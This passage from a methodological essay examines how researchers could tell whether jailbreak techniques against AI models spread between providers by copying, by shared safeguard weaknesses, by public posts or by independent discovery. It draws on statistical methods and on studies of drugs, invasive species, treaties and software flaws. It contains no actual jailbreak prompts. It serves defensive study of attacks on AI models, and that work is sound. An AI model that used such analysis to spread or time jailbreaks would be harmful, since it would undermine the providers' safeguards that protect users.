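Weighting earlier cases by how similar the providers' safeguards are would bring shared weakness back into the result, although it would be easier because testers can measure this similarity by trying the same prompts on each model. Suppose that B and C have similar safeguards, D's are different, and people discover X independently at each company. X works at B, so it probably works at C and probably fails at D. The next record of X will tend to come at C, and the coefficient will be positive although nobody copied anything. Shalizi and Thomas described the same chain of inference, with a love of thrills in place of safeguards. Stratifying cannot remove this effect, because C and D differ in their similarity to B.

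Shared users are a better choice because an attacker who uses both providers could carry X from one to the other. The two measures may still be related, since companies with similar products may attract the same users and also train their models in similar ways. The researcher would then have to include both weights in the model and check whether shared users still matter among providers with equally similar safeguards. This is impossible if the two measures always vary together. Manski's 1993 article reached a comparable conclusion about social groups, finding that inference is difficult or impossible if the variables that define the groups are fully determined by those that directly affect behaviour, or vice versa.

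Even an ideal measure of shared users would not separate the third kind of shock from copying. People who use both B and C can carry technique X from one to the other, but they can also learn it from the same forum. In both cases, X appears at B and C within a few days and the user overlap is high.

### A test for hidden common causes

A post that affects both B and C often raises activity at both at once, while copying from B to C takes at least a little time. *Identification of Causal Diffusion Effects Under Structural Stationarity* (Egami, 2018) bases a test on this difference. Egami studied whether attacks on refugees in one German county led to attacks in nearby counties the following month. Neighbouring counties share economic conditions and policies, so their attacks could rise and fall together without one county influencing another.

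A researcher might apply the test to jailbreaks when estimating whether use of X at B in week 10 increases its use at C in week 11. The researcher would first check whether use at B in week 10 is associated with use at C in the same week, after adjusting for use at both providers in week 9 and any other control variables. If copying takes at least until the following week, use at B in week 10 cannot have affected use at C in week 10. Use at C in week 10 therefore serves as a *placebo outcome*, one that the supposed cause cannot affect. An association between the two would indicate that something else is driving both.

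Egami proved that, under certain assumptions, the placebo association is absent exactly when the control variables account for all the common causes. The test can detect both prior similarity and hidden influences that several units share. A researcher may still miss a common cause if there is too little data or the statistical model is wrong.

The main assumption, *structural stationarity*, is that if one variable affects another in one period, it does so in every period, although the size and even the direction of the effect may change. For jailbreaks, this would be reasonable if online publicity always has some influence on what attackers try. It would fail if a common cause operated in week 11 but not in week 10, for example because a post about X appeared on the first day of week 11, and the placebo outcome would not reveal the problem.

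The periods also have to be short enough that use at one provider doesn't affect use at another within the same period. If real attackers copy within a day, as the players in Chen and colleagues' online game mostly did, use at B on Monday could affect use at C on Wednesday of the same week, and the test would misclassify contagion as a hidden cause. Daily data would be safer. The test also needs data on use instead of first records, because it relies on outcomes that can recur.

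When the test finds a problem, Egami proposes a correction, which in its simplest form subtracts the placebo association from the main estimate. In Germany this removed a large upward bias, and hate crimes turned out to spread only to counties with a high proportion of school dropouts. But the correction works only if the hidden cause is equally strong and equally unevenly distributed in both periods. A post that attracts most of its readers in the first few days does not meet this condition. The researcher will subtract too much if the post's effect is fading and too little if it is still growing.

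### Outside bursts and chains of events

Hawkes processes offer another way to separate outside shocks from contagion, which is to include both in the rate. Wheatley, Schatz and Sornette (2018), in *The ARMA Point Process and its Estimation*, combine them in a single model, named after a standard model for time series. As in a basic Hawkes process, some events are immigrants from outside and every event can trigger offspring. In addition, each immigrant sets off a burst of events:

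rate(t) = background + sum, over every past immigrant j, of b(t − tⱼ) + sum, over every past event i, of μ(t − tᵢ)

The function b describes the burst, and μ describes how events of any kind trigger others. In one version of the model, the immigrants are missing from the data. That version suits a public post, which produces a burst of jailbreaks but is not itself a jailbreak.

Two differences help to separate bursts from triggering. The source of a burst produces all of its events directly, whereas triggered events can trigger further events. The two may also fade at different rates. If b and μ both decline exponentially, the extra activity after an average event is the sum of two curves, one declining at the burst's rate and the other at a rate that depends on the triggering. It would be fairly easy to distinguish a post that attracts attention for two days from copying that continues for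 two months. If both lasted a week, the two curves would merge into one, and the timing of pairs of events would no longer distinguish them.

Leaving bursts out of the model can reverse the conclusion. Wheatley and colleagues simulated sequences of 500 events in which all the clustering came from outside bursts, so the true number of direct offspring per event was 0. An ordinary Hawkes process gave an average estimate of 0.81, while the combined model gave 0.01. When the events instead triggered one another and there were no bursts, the combined model estimated 0.79, close to the true value of 0.8.

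These results depend on bursts being reasonably far apart. Another set of simulations had 1,000 events per run and a true value of 0.5 offspring per event. The average estimate rose from 0.39 when immigrants were rare to 0.60 when they were twenty times as frequent, and the estimated burst size fell from 6.2 events to 3.7, although the true size was always 5. As the bursts overlapped more, the model attributed more activity to triggering. New jailbreaks appear often enough that their publicity may well overlap too.

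The combined model also relies on assumptions about the shape of each part. Without them, common exposure and contagion can produce the same average rates and the same correlations between events at every time lag. Jung and Lee (2026) show this in *Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes* by constructing pairs of models for several streams of events, which could be one stream for each provider. In each pair, a hidden common signal drives the streams in one model, and events trigger further events in the other. A researcher who looks only at average rates and correlations can't tell the two models apart, however long the record.

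Jung and Lee found that the way events cluster in threes can still distinguish copying from a common cause, at least in systems of two or three streams. When the signals are weak, this clustering is of limited use in samples of realistic size. *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks* (2025) instead looks for hidden drivers in the pattern of correlations across many streams. One of its main theorems assumes that every influence fades along the same curve, which would rule out a difference in timing between a post that has its effect over two days and copying that continues for two months.

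All of these methods require streams of recurring events, so a researcher would need the providers' logs of repeated use to apply them.

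## Simulation studies in which the true cause is known

In a simulation, the researcher chooses what causes the events and can then check whether a model identifies that cause. The simulations closest to the jailbreak problem are in a chapter of Martínez Bustos's doctoral thesis, *Causal Inferential Dynamic Network Analysis* (2023). Philip Leifeld and Laurence Brandenberger worked on the chapter with him, and in 2026 the three published a journal article developed from it. The article's abstract appears in the University of Manchester's *New Publication in the Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* (2026).

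The chapter is about actors who adopt behaviours, such as countries that ratify treaties. In a study of jailbreaks, providers would replace countries and techniques would replace treaties. The fit is imperfect because providers do not choose their jailbreaks as countries choose which treaties to ratify. But the statistical problem is the same, and Martínez Bustos's term "influence" corresponds to contagion.

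### The same coefficient from opposite causes

Martínez Bustos gave every simulated actor and every behaviour a random number between 0 and 1, which could represent a position on a political scale. The computer then generated up to two events per time step. For each event it chose an actor and a behaviour, with probabilities that mixed two causes:

chance of a pair = π × similarity part + (1 − π) × influence part

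The similarity part depends only on how close the actor's number is to the behaviour's. Under this part, an actor at 0.4 is 1.6 times as likely to choose a behaviour at 0.2 as a behaviour at 0.9. The influence part doesn't use the behaviour's number, and makes an actor more likely to choose behaviours that similar actors chose recently. Choices are all independent when π = 1 and all depend on earlier choices when π = 0.

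He then fitted a relational event model with a single term, which measured how recently similar actors had chosen the same behaviour. The coefficient was 273.33 (standard error 23.48) for a sequence in which influence dominated (π = 0.1) and 239.02 (standard error 23.90) for one in which similarity dominated (π = 0.9). The coefficients are so large partly because of how the thesis scales the term, so their size means little by itself. But both are at least ten standard errors above zero, and the difference between them is only about as large as its standard error. A researcher who had only the second sequence would report strong influence in data where most choices were independent.

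This comparison uses just one simulated sequence of each kind, with five actors, two behaviours and more than 500 events. The conditions were unusually good for the model because the term had exactly the same form as the simulated influence and Martínez Bustos used the true half-life. A researcher with real data would have to guess both the form and the half-life.

The model fails because, as Shalizi and Thomas explained, one actor's choice indicates what similar actors are likely to choose, even if nobody copies.

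### Testing for influence by shuffling the dates

The thesis tries to solve this problem with a *shuffle test*. Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian introduced the test in *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks* (2008) to find out whether users of the photo-sharing site Flickr started using a tag because their friends had used it.

They first estimated how strongly a user's chance of starting to use a tag rose with the number of friends who already used it. They then kept the same users and friendships, randomly shuffled the starting dates among the users of that tag, and repeated the estimate. If friends use the same tags only because they have similar interests, it should not matter who started first, and the estimate should barely change. If they copy one another, shuffling the dates should lower the estimate. In an extreme case, people stand in a line and each adopts a tag only after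 the person on their left has. After shuffling, only about half of the adoptions would still follow that order.

This reasoning assumes that, without influence, everyone's starting date is drawn independently from the same distribution. Friends may affect whether a person ever uses the tag, but not when they start. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues proved that, under this assumption and some conditions on the network, the estimate is very likely to be close to its expected value in a large network, so shuffling the dates should change it little.

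Anagnostopoulos and colleagues also simulated events on the real Flickr network. Shuffling lowered the estimates when they simulated influence, but left them nearly unchanged for almost all tags when they simulated only shared circumstances. Shuffling also changed little for 1,700 real tags, although friends' tagging was strongly correlated, so they concluded that influence was not a likely source of the correlation.

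In Martínez Bustos's version, the researcher first fits a relational event model to the real sequence. If the coefficient on recent choices by similar actors is not significant, the test ends with no evidence of either influence or similarity. Otherwise the researcher randomly reassigns the dates of all the events and refits the model, perhaps 1,000 times. The resulting coefficients show what to expect if similar actors choose the same behaviours but timing does not matter. If the real coefficient is larger than 95% of them, the researcher rejects prior similarity as a sufficient explanation. The test gave the right answer for both of the sequences above.

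Martínez Bustos then ran 100 simulations for each of several values of π, with five actors, five behaviours, 300 time steps and a half-life of 5 steps. The test was highly sensitive when influence had at least half the weight, and less sensitive as the weight shifted towards similarity. When there was no influence, the test still reported it in slightly more than the 5% of cases its threshold allows.

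The test lost its power in sequences shorter than about 300 time steps, with fewer than five behaviours, or when influence faded slowly. Influence that lasts for most of the sequence looks much like a permanent similarity. The test worked better with few actors and many behaviours, which fits jailbreaks because there are few leading providers and many techniques. Data that are strong in one of these respects can make up for weakness in another.

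The number of events is a bigger problem. Two years of daily records would have more than 700 time steps, most of them without events, and Martínez Bustos treats a low rate of events as equivalent to a short sequence. A few dozen first records are far fewer than the 500 or more events in his two example sequences. His simulated actors could also choose the same behaviour repeatedly, whereas a technique can have only one first record at each provider. He expects the test to work for one-time events but leaves this to future research. A study of jailbreaks that found no influence would therefore be weak evidence that there was none.

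A significant result is more informative, but the thesis's claim that it "conclusively demonstrates social influence" is too strong. The thesis itself sets conditions for the test, and jailbreaks are likely to violate them. One condition is that the events must not change how similar the actors are. Martínez Bustos considers violations of this condition uncommon and says that no statistical remedy exists for them. With jailbreaks they would be routine if the researcher measured similarity by the providers' safeguards, because a provider that patches a flaw becomes less like one that has not.

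### What shuffling does to a public post

Another condition is that the researcher has included every common cause. The thesis simulations contain only influence and prior similarity, with no outside event that temporarily makes one behaviour popular, such as a public post about technique X.

Suppose there are three techniques, X, Y and Z, and three providers, A, B and C, and nobody copies a technique from one provider to another. Somebody publishes X on day 100, and the first records of it appear at A on day 101, B on day 103 and C on day 106. The records of Y are from days 20, 150 and 280, and those of Z are from days 60, 200 and 330.

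Martínez Bustos's version of the test shuffles all nine dates together and reassigns them. The table shows one possible outcome for X under this method and another from shuffling only X's own dates. The counts are of providers already reached, weighted with a half-life of 10 days.

| Dates of X | Day at A | Day at B | Day at C | Count at second record | Count at third record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
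| Real | 101 | 103 | 106 | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Shuffled across all techniques | 280 | 20 | 103 | 0.003 | Almost 0 |
| Shuffled within X | 106 | 101 | 103 | 0.87 | 1.52 |

Shuffling across all techniques breaks up the cluster of records that the post produced. In a larger dataset with several such posts, the real coefficient would probably exceed nearly all the shuffled ones, and the researcher would conclude that the techniques spread by contagion. The shuffled sequences contain neither contagion nor the effect of the posts, so a difference between them and the real sequence could be due to either.

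In discussing treaties, Martínez Bustos argues that outside shocks are "already factored into the shuffle test", because the shuffled sequences have the same number of events at each time as the real one. This is correct for a shock that affects all behaviours equally. If a school holiday brings more attackers in July, every shuffled sequence also has more events in July. But shuffling does not preserve which technique was common in July, so his argument does not cover a post about technique X alone. He recommends further research on outside shocks but sees no immediate cause for concern.

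His own analysis of a related problem suggests that there is one. Countries with long coastlines might ratify environmental treaties sooner than others even if no country influences another. Shuffling would then remove the link between coastlines and dates along with any influence, and he concludes that the test would fail. A post affects the timing of a technique's records much as a coastline affects the timing of a country's ratifications.

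The original test does not have this weakness because Anagnostopoulos and colleagues shuffled dates only among users of the same tag. Some tags, such as "halloween" and "katrina", were used in bursts, and this shuffling preserves those bursts. Shuffling within X would likewise keep the three records between days 101 and 106.

However, it would also leave the count of providers already reached unchanged, as the last row shows, so a test using only this count could never find contagion. As with stratifying by technique, the researcher would need a term that differs between providers, such as exposure through shared users.

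Suppose B and C share many users, while A shares few with either. If X spreads through shared users, the records at B and C should tend to be adjacent in the sequence. But they are adjacent in four of the six possible orders of A, B and C, so a single technique provides almost no evidence. A researcher who looked only at the order would need eight techniques, all with B and C adjacent, to bring the probability of a coincidence below 5%. The length of the gaps between records would add some information.

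Even that result could occur without copying. If A has the most users and attracts the most attackers, it may have the first record of every technique. B and C will then always be next to each other in the order of records, although nobody has carried a technique between them. The original shuffle test assumes that every provider's dates come from the same distribution, which is unlikely.

### Looking both backward and forward

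Leifeld, Martínez and Brandenberger return to the problem in their 2026 article, *Disentangling Social Contagion from Prior Similarity in Time-Ordered Behavior Sequences*. According to the abstract published by the University of Manchester, backward-looking relational event models confound contagion with prior similarity. The count of providers already reached is backward-looking because its value for C on day 106 depends only on the earlier records at A and B. The article proposes statistics that use information from both earlier and later in the sequence.

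Looking at later events is useful because they cannot cause earlier ones. If records of X at similar providers are associated with a record at B whether they come before or after it, prior similarity may be enough to explain the association. The abstract calls the benchmark an "atemporal prior similarity null distribution", which means the results to expect if similarity matters but timing does not. A researcher can test several possible routes of contagion against it. The abstract reports that simulations and four empirical cases show that the approach effectively separates contagion from prior similarity.

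It does not claim that the approach separates contagion from outside shocks, and there is reason to doubt that the approach could without further information. Unlike prior similarity, which is lasting, a post starts to have an effect on a particular day. In the example, B's record comes two days after A's and three days before C's, whether people copied X or read about it in the post. A benchmark in which timing doesn't matter would not reproduce the cluster around day 103, so a test that attributed every departure from the benchmark to contagion would make the same mistake as shuffling across techniques.

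A researcher could instead compare the data with a benchmark that includes posts, but the results would depend on assumptions about how the effect of a post grows and fades.

### Lasting differences that nobody measured

Techniques and providers also differ in ways that don't depend on the date. Juozaitienė and Wit (2022), in *Nodal heterogeneity may induce ghost triadic effects in relational event models*, studied what happens when a model ignores such differences. A *triadic effect* is the influence of a third party on an interaction between two others, as when two people start emailing each other because they share a colleague.

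One study simulated 10,000 events among 100 individuals and repeated the simulation 20 times. Individuals varied in how readily they contacted others and in how much contact they attracted. Someone one standard deviation above average in popularity attracted events at about 3.7 times the typical rate. The simulation included no triadic effects, but a relational event model that did not account for these individual differences estimated strong ones. The largest error was for transitive closure, in which A contacts C after A has contacted B and B has contacted C. Popular people receive messages from nearly everyone, including people with whom they share contacts, so the model wrongly attributed the effect of their popularity to the shared contacts.

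The four-cycle term, which raises the hazard of a technique at B if A and B have already had another technique in common, could produce the same kind of error. Some techniques work on most models, and some providers attract most of the attackers. Those techniques will often appear at those providers, so the coefficient could be positive even if A and B have nothing special in common.

To remedy this, Juozaitienė and Wit add *random effects*, which give each individual one unobserved multiplier for making contact and another for receiving it. The researchers assume that the logarithms of these multipliers follow a normal distribution, and they estimate how widely the multipliers vary. In the simulations, their estimates were close to the true variation. In a real dataset of 82,614 emails among 176 employees of a manufacturing company, emails that completed a triangle seemed to have a higher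 hazard than spontaneous ones until the researchers added random effects, which made the two hazards almost identical.

A study of jailbreaks could give every technique and every provider a random effect. The estimates for providers would probably be poor, because Juozaitienė and Wit found that accuracy depended much more on the number of individuals than on the number of events. Their least accurate results came from simulations with only 10 individuals, about the number of leading AI providers. There would be more techniques, but little information about each, because a technique can have at most ten first records, one at each of ten providers. In the main simulations, individuals made and received an average of 100 contacts each.

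The random effects in their model also stay constant over time, so they could account for X being easier to use than Y, but not for a post that makes X popular from day 100 onwards.

Reinhart and Greenhouse (2018), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, found a similar problem in a type of Hawkes process in which the rate of crime in a place depends on local conditions, such as population density, and on recent crimes nearby. They simulated 100 datasets in which two unrelated local conditions affected the rate, and fitted the model with and without the second condition.

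Leaving it out raised the estimated number of further crimes that each crime directly triggered by an average of 0.18. If the true number were 0.5, each crime that wasn't itself triggered would lead to an average of 1 further crime over the whole chain, but the model would estimate 2.1. The model also overestimated how long the triggering lasted, by an average of 70%. Crimes were close together in places with a high rate, and the model treated this as the result of more triggering over a longer period.

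The same thing appeared to happen with 2,892 real burglaries in Pittsburgh. When population density was the only local condition in the model, the estimate was 0.764 further burglaries per burglary. It fell to 0.589 when Reinhart and Greenhouse added four more neighbourhood characteristics. They thought even this might be too high, because the model's errors over time resembled those in a simulation with a missing condition. By the 500th event in that simulation, the model had predicted 150 too few. Such a check can show that something is missing, but it does not identify what.

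A study of jailbreaks that leaves out the quality of techniques is likely to overestimate contagion in the same way. The omitted conditions in these simulations never changed, so they are closer to differences in quality than to a post. Outside bursts, which are closer to a post, had a similar effect on an ordinary Hawkes process in Wheatley and colleagues' simulations.

Missing events can have the opposite effect. Reinhart and Greenhouse ran 50 simulations in which each crime triggered an average of 0.5 others, some of them outside the observed area. The average estimate was 0.34 and rose to 0.47 when they corrected for the boundary. If some providers never publish their jailbreaks, the model will miss any unpublished jailbreaks that a published one led to. There is no reason to expect this error to cancel out the one from unmeasured differences.

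Reinhart and Greenhouse are less optimistic about random effects than Juozaitienė and Wit. They cite research on spatial models in which random effects biased the coefficients of measured conditions in arbitrary ways, especially when an unmeasured condition was correlated with a measured one. The two positions are compatible because Juozaitienė and Wit generated their data from the same kind of random effects that they included in the model, and those effects were unrelated to anything else in it. With jailbreaks, correlations between unmeasured and measured conditions are likely. For instance, a provider's popularity is probably related to how many users it shares with other providers, a number that a study of contagion would use as a weight.

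### Comparing predictions with and without influence

A researcher can also test for contagion by checking whether information about earlier cases improves predictions of the next one. Soni, Ramirez and Eisenstein (2018), in *Detecting Social Influence in Event Cascades by Comparing Discriminative Rankers*, trained two models to rank the accounts in a social network by how likely each was to have the next event. The first model used each account's position in the network and its own past activity, and the second also used the past events of the account's neighbours. They then compared the rankings on later events that neither model had used in training, and treated it as evidence of influence if the second model ranked the correct accounts higher.

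The study simulated events on a real network of Twitter users, with separate settings for influence, similarity between neighbours, and an account's tendency to repeat its own behaviour. It usually generated 100 sequences of 5,000 events for each combination of settings. It compared its method with the shuffle test and a test based on Hawkes processes, which checks whether adding influence significantly improves the fit.

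With complete data and the correct rate of fading, all three tests rarely found influence where there was none, even when neighbours were very similar. The Hawkes test detected real influence most often, as expected, because a Hawkes process had generated the data. The shuffle test detected it least often, which Soni and colleagues attribute to the test using only the first event at each account and not the time between events. First records of jailbreaks contain no repeated events, so the other two tests would lose some of their advantage in a study based on them.

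The Hawkes test became unreliable when influence was assumed to fade more slowly than it really did. It then treated old, irrelevant events as causes, and in some settings its false positive rate approached 100%. The comparison of rankings remained reliable under a wide range of assumptions about fading, which is a considerable advantage for studying jailbreaks because nobody knows how quickly the influence of an earlier case fades.

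Soni and colleagues also deleted 99% of the events from sequences of different lengths, which left about 50 events in a sequence of 5,000. When they deleted events at random, both methods had false-positive rates of about 5%, and the comparison of rankings was better at detecting real influence, particularly in shorter sequences. When they deleted long blocks at the beginning and end, the Hawkes test often found influence that did not exist. The comparison of rankings did not, although it missed more real influence when little data remained.

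To apply the method to jailbreaks, a researcher could rank the providers that have no record of X yet and check which of them has the next record. A post that raises the hazard of X equally at all of them would not change their ranking, so it would not look like contagion. It could look like contagion if the researcher ranked all technique-provider pairs together, because the post would move every pair involving X up the list. The second model could then use recent records of X to predict more of them, and its predictions would be better even though nobody had copied anything.

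The simulations do not test how well the method works when there is a hidden common cause. Soni and colleagues calculated the trait that made neighbours similar from the network's structure, and both models had information about each account's position in it. The first model could therefore account for much of the similarity without using neighbours' past events. Soni and colleagues state that their method still requires the usual assumption that there are no unobserved common causes. If users of B and C learn about X on a forum unknown to the researcher, a record at B will help the second model predict the next one at C, and the researcher will mistake the forum's effect for contagion.

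## Observational studies of other kinds of spread

Nobody knows the true cause of real events, but researchers can measure an outside driver, add it to the model and check whether the apparent contagion remains. The best-known example concerns the antibiotic tetracycline, which went on sale in the United States in November 1953. James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied when doctors in four small Illinois cities began to prescribe it, and their book *Medical Innovation* (1966) became a standard case of contagion between colleagues.

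In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) suspected that marketing was responsible instead. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the country in the first year, about two a week. Van den Bulte and Lilien measured marketing by counting advertising pages in three medical magazines and assuming that the effect of each page faded by 25% a month.

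They then modelled the month in which each of 121 doctors first prescribed tetracycline. They measured a doctor's exposure to colleagues who already prescribed it in four ways, based on whom the doctors named as advisers and discussion partners or on how similar their contacts were. Without advertising in the model, all four coefficients were positive and three were significant at the 1% level. The odds of adopting in a given month were two to three times as high for a doctor with the maximum exposure as for one with none. When the model included advertising, none of the four coefficients was significant and two were negative.

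The advertising measure was the same for every doctor, so it resembles a public post about a single technique. But Lederle's advertising built up as more doctors adopted the drug, and its correlation with the exposure measures was between 0.68 and 0.80. When two drivers rise together, a model can easily attribute the effect of one to the other, so the loss of significance doesn't prove that colleagues had no influence. Van den Bulte and Lilien concede that their model does not separate hearing about a drug from deciding that it is good, and that this could hide a moderate influence of colleagues on the decision. The doctors' own accounts are compatible with such an influence. For the original influence, 57% credited a salesman and 7% a colleague, but 28% named colleagues as their final source of information and only 5% named salesmen.

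Letting the baseline vary freely from month to month controls for advertising without measuring it, much as stratifying by technique controls for a public post. Peter Marsden and Joel Podolny did this in 1990 and found no significant contagion, as Van den Bulte and Lilien point out. But a later analysis of the same data gave each city its own baseline at each point in time, averaged the four exposure measures, and found that doctors' networks did contribute. With only 105 adoptions in the data, the answer seems to depend on how the researcher builds the model.

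Iyengar (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, still found contagion in the spread of another new product after accounting for marketing. Its strength depended on how much the earlier adopters used the product, which is harder to explain by advertising alone.

Prior similarity can distort estimates of influence as badly as advertising can. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing Influence-Based Contagion from Homophily-Driven Diffusion in Dynamic Networks*, followed 27.4 million users of an instant-messaging network as some of them adopted a mobile application. They matched users whose friends had adopted it with users who had no such friends but were similar in behaviour, demographics and location. Methods without this matching overestimated influence by 300–700%. Similarity explained more than half of the apparent contagion. Some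 influence remained after matching, but matching can remove only the effects of measured similarities.

### Alien species

The data most like first records of jailbreaks come from ecology. *Analysing ecological dynamics with relational event models* (Juozaitiene, Seebens and colleagues, 2023) studies plants, birds, mammals and insects that people carried, deliberately or by accident, beyond their native ranges. Each event is the first record of a species in a region, so species correspond to techniques and regions to providers. The dataset has 16,403 events for 4,835 species in 272 regions between 1880 and 2005. On average, a species had only three to five first records, depending on the group.

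Several terms in the model depend on where a species has already arrived. The trade term is the logarithm of a region's total trade that year with regions that already have the species. This resembles exposure through shared users, with trade in place of users. The temperature term is the smallest difference in temperature between the region and any region that has the species, and the distance term uses the distance to the nearest such region. Another term records whether the species is already present elsewhere in the same colonial empire.

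Each degree of temperature difference lowered the rate of first records by 15.8% for plants, 8.5% for insects, 6.2% for mammals and 5.1% for birds. Greater distance also lowered the rate. Colonial ties had no significant effect for any group, although people expected them to matter because many trade routes date from colonial times.

Juozaitiene and colleagues estimated a separate coefficient for trade in each of five periods of about 25 years, and found that trade with affected regions raised the rate of first records until 1930 and lowered it afterwards. They suggest the effect reversed because trade grew faster than the number of new species and shifted from goods that often carry species, such as grain and wood, to goods that rarely do, such as electronics. Trade figures were missing for some countries and years, and the researchers filled many of the gaps by assuming exponential growth.

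Species certainly spread between regions in these data, because a species does not evolve separately in two regions and every alien population must have come from somewhere else. Yet the coefficient for one of the main routes of spread was negative for 75 years. In a study of jailbreaks, a negative coefficient on shared users would likewise not prove that attackers never carry techniques between providers.

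The ecological study cannot show that the model can distinguish spread from independent discovery, because independent discovery was impossible in the case it examined. The model was used only to identify which routes and conditions affected the spread.

Juozaitiene and colleagues also found evidence of links between species. For the 30 most widespread species in each group, they estimated whether one species was more likely to appear in a region where a particular other species had been the latest arrival. For mammals, the effect was significant only if the model took order into account, so that mink after muskrat, for example, could differ from muskrat after mink. A similar link between jailbreak techniques could mean that one technique enables another, or that testers try techniques in a standard order.

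A region with many botanists will record new plants sooner than a region with few. To allow for this, the model includes the number of native and alien species recorded in each region by 1880 as a rough measure of search effort. This measure had a significant effect for plants, insects and mammals. A study of jailbreaks could similarly use the number of reports each provider had received before the study began.

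But this number is fixed for all 125 years, while search effort probably changed. The baseline rate for mammals has two waves that coincide with the world wars, which the researchers attribute partly to reduced trade and travel and partly to reduced recording. The regions with the highest rates after adjustment include New Zealand, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, most of which have a long history of careful recording. The measure therefore may not have removed all differences in search effort. A study of jailbreaks would have the same problem if a company opened a bug bounty halfway through.

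The researchers published in 2023 but only used data up to 2005. Noticing a species, confirming that it is reproducing and publishing the record takes an average of 10 to 15 years, so the later data are too incomplete. A study of AI providers would need its own cut-off, based on the providers' reporting lags. A cut-off helps with missing records, but it does not correct the recorded dates. If a species reached France before Spain but Spanish biologists noticed it sooner, the model would still have the order wrong.

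Boschi and Wit fitted a simpler model to the mammal data, which had 799 first records of 186 species in 153 regions. They kept distance, trade and temperature, and gave each species a random effect for how readily it spreads, the equivalent of a jailbreak technique's quality. They did not include search effort, though it mattered for mammals in the earlier study. They were demonstrating the method and did not aim to explain the data fully. Even the larger models explained only 12% to 26% of the variation, although the practical maximum for a model of this kind is about 56%.

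### Treaties and gang attacks

Unlike species, which do not choose where to go, governments choose which treaties to ratify. In his thesis, Martínez Bustos applied his shuffle test to 1,971 ratifications of 11 treaties by 189 countries. About 95% of the 2,079 possible country-treaty pairs ended in ratification, so the evidence of influence had to come from the timing.

The test indicated influence with all 11 treaties, but not when he kept only four. The original result could still be right, because the test also lost its power in his simulations with fewer than five behaviours. But it might have depended on a few treaties that many governments ratified at about the same time, perhaps after an international summit, and the test cannot rule this out.

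Violence between gangs is easier to interpret. In *Rivalries, reputation, retaliation, and repetition*, Gravel, Valasik and colleagues (2023) used a relational event model to study three years of conflicts between gangs in part of Los Angeles. They knew which gang attacked which. If gang A attacks gang B and B then attacks A, the second attack may be retaliation. If A attacks B again, they call it inertia, and if A then attacks C, the violence has spread to another gang. A simple count of recent attacks would mix all three.

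They also had information about established rivalries, the gangs' characteristics and how close together the gangs were. Without it, attacks between two long-standing rivals could have looked as if each one set off the next. Retaliation was still important after they accounted for these factors, but established rivalries and inertia were stronger drivers of future violence. Gangs were also more likely to attack several others in quick succession, which the researchers attribute to a first attack boosting processes within the gang.

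It is reasonable to call one of the terms retaliation because the data include the direction of the attacks and information about rivalries. A record of technique X at provider B has no such direction, and it does not show whether the person responsible had seen X work at A, read about it or invented it.

### How often people find the same flaw independently

For jailbreaks that exploit a shared weakness, the main alternative to copying is independent discovery, which is impossible for species. Computer security researchers have tried to measure how often people independently discover the same ordinary software flaw.

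*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws in four software projects. At least two parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The rate was 21.9% for Android, 14.0% for Firefox, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% (2 of 57 flaws) for the encryption library OpenSSL.

Ablon and Bogart (2017) found a much lower rate in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report. They studied more than 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that a private group had kept secret. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock. The figure was 0.87% in a typical 90-day period and about 40% over the full 14 years.

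The studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw if any two parties reported it, including the developer's own staff or automated testing system. Ablon and Bogart counted only cases in which an outsider publicly disclosed a flaw that the private group already had, so a flaw that a second group found and also kept secret did not count. The private group also looked for flaws that would be useful in operations, whereas software companies receive reports of many other kinds of flaws.

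Neither study could observe every rediscovery. Once a developer has fixed a flaw, people have little reason to report it again, so the count in *Taking Stock* effectively ends with the fix. Records can also overcount or undercount rediscoveries. An earlier version of *Taking Stock* had rates about 3 percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox, in part because Google's testing system had generated some of the Chrome duplicates automatically. OpenSSL's records credit only one finder for Heartbleed, a flaw that a Google researcher and a Finnish company discovered within days of each other.

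Some of the discoveries may not have been independent. Herr and colleagues point out that when well-known researchers keep finding flaws in one piece of software, others may decide to look there too. For Chrome, the largest group of duplicate reports arrived in the first week. Herr and colleagues suggest that Chrome's relatively open records may have drawn attention to similar flaws. Duplicates that arose this way would be closer to contagion or prompted detection than to coincidence.

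More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within about a month of the original report. If people can independently find the same flaw this quickly, a two-week gap between jailbreak records at A and B is weak evidence of copying. The figure probably overstates the speed, though, because a fix would keep many later rediscoveries out of the records.

Both studies measured how often people found the same flaw in the same product, so their rates are not a good estimate of how many matching jailbreaks to expect without copying. For 40 techniques, 12.7% would be about five matches and 5.76% would be about two. But a technique can appear independently at two AI providers only if both companies' models have the weakness and somebody finds it in each.

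### What jailbreak researchers could borrow

| Subject | What helped to separate the explanations | Could a study of jailbreaks use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tetracycline | A monthly measure of advertising | Yes for public posts, but not for private sharing |
| Messaging users | Millions of people to match | Not with a handful of providers, though perhaps with their users |
| Alien species | Measured routes and conditions, and a proxy for search effort | Yes, but techniques can also arise independently |
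| Treaties | Many countries and nearly complete ratification | Probably not, because first records are few |
| Gang attacks | A known attacker and victim for each event | Only if someone can link the same attacker at two providers |
| Software flaws | The identity of each person or group reporting a flaw | Yes for bug bounties, but rarely for malicious use |

The tetracycline design is probably the easiest to copy. Van den Bulte and Lilien measured advertising more than 40 years later by counting pages in old magazines. Researchers could similarly look up the dates of public posts about jailbreaks long after the first records. They would have the same difficulty if posts and first records increased together. They would also miss techniques that people shared only in private, as some of the Discord users in Shen and colleagues' study did.

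As in the survey of doctors, bug bounty organizers could also ask everyone who reports a technique where they learned it and whether they had seen it work on another company's model. Some people would forget or lie, and malicious attackers would not answer. But even a few dozen honest answers would add evidence about copying that can't be obtained from dates alone.

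## Experiments that try the same jailbreak on several providers' models

Researchers can test for shared weakness directly by trying one technique on models from several companies.

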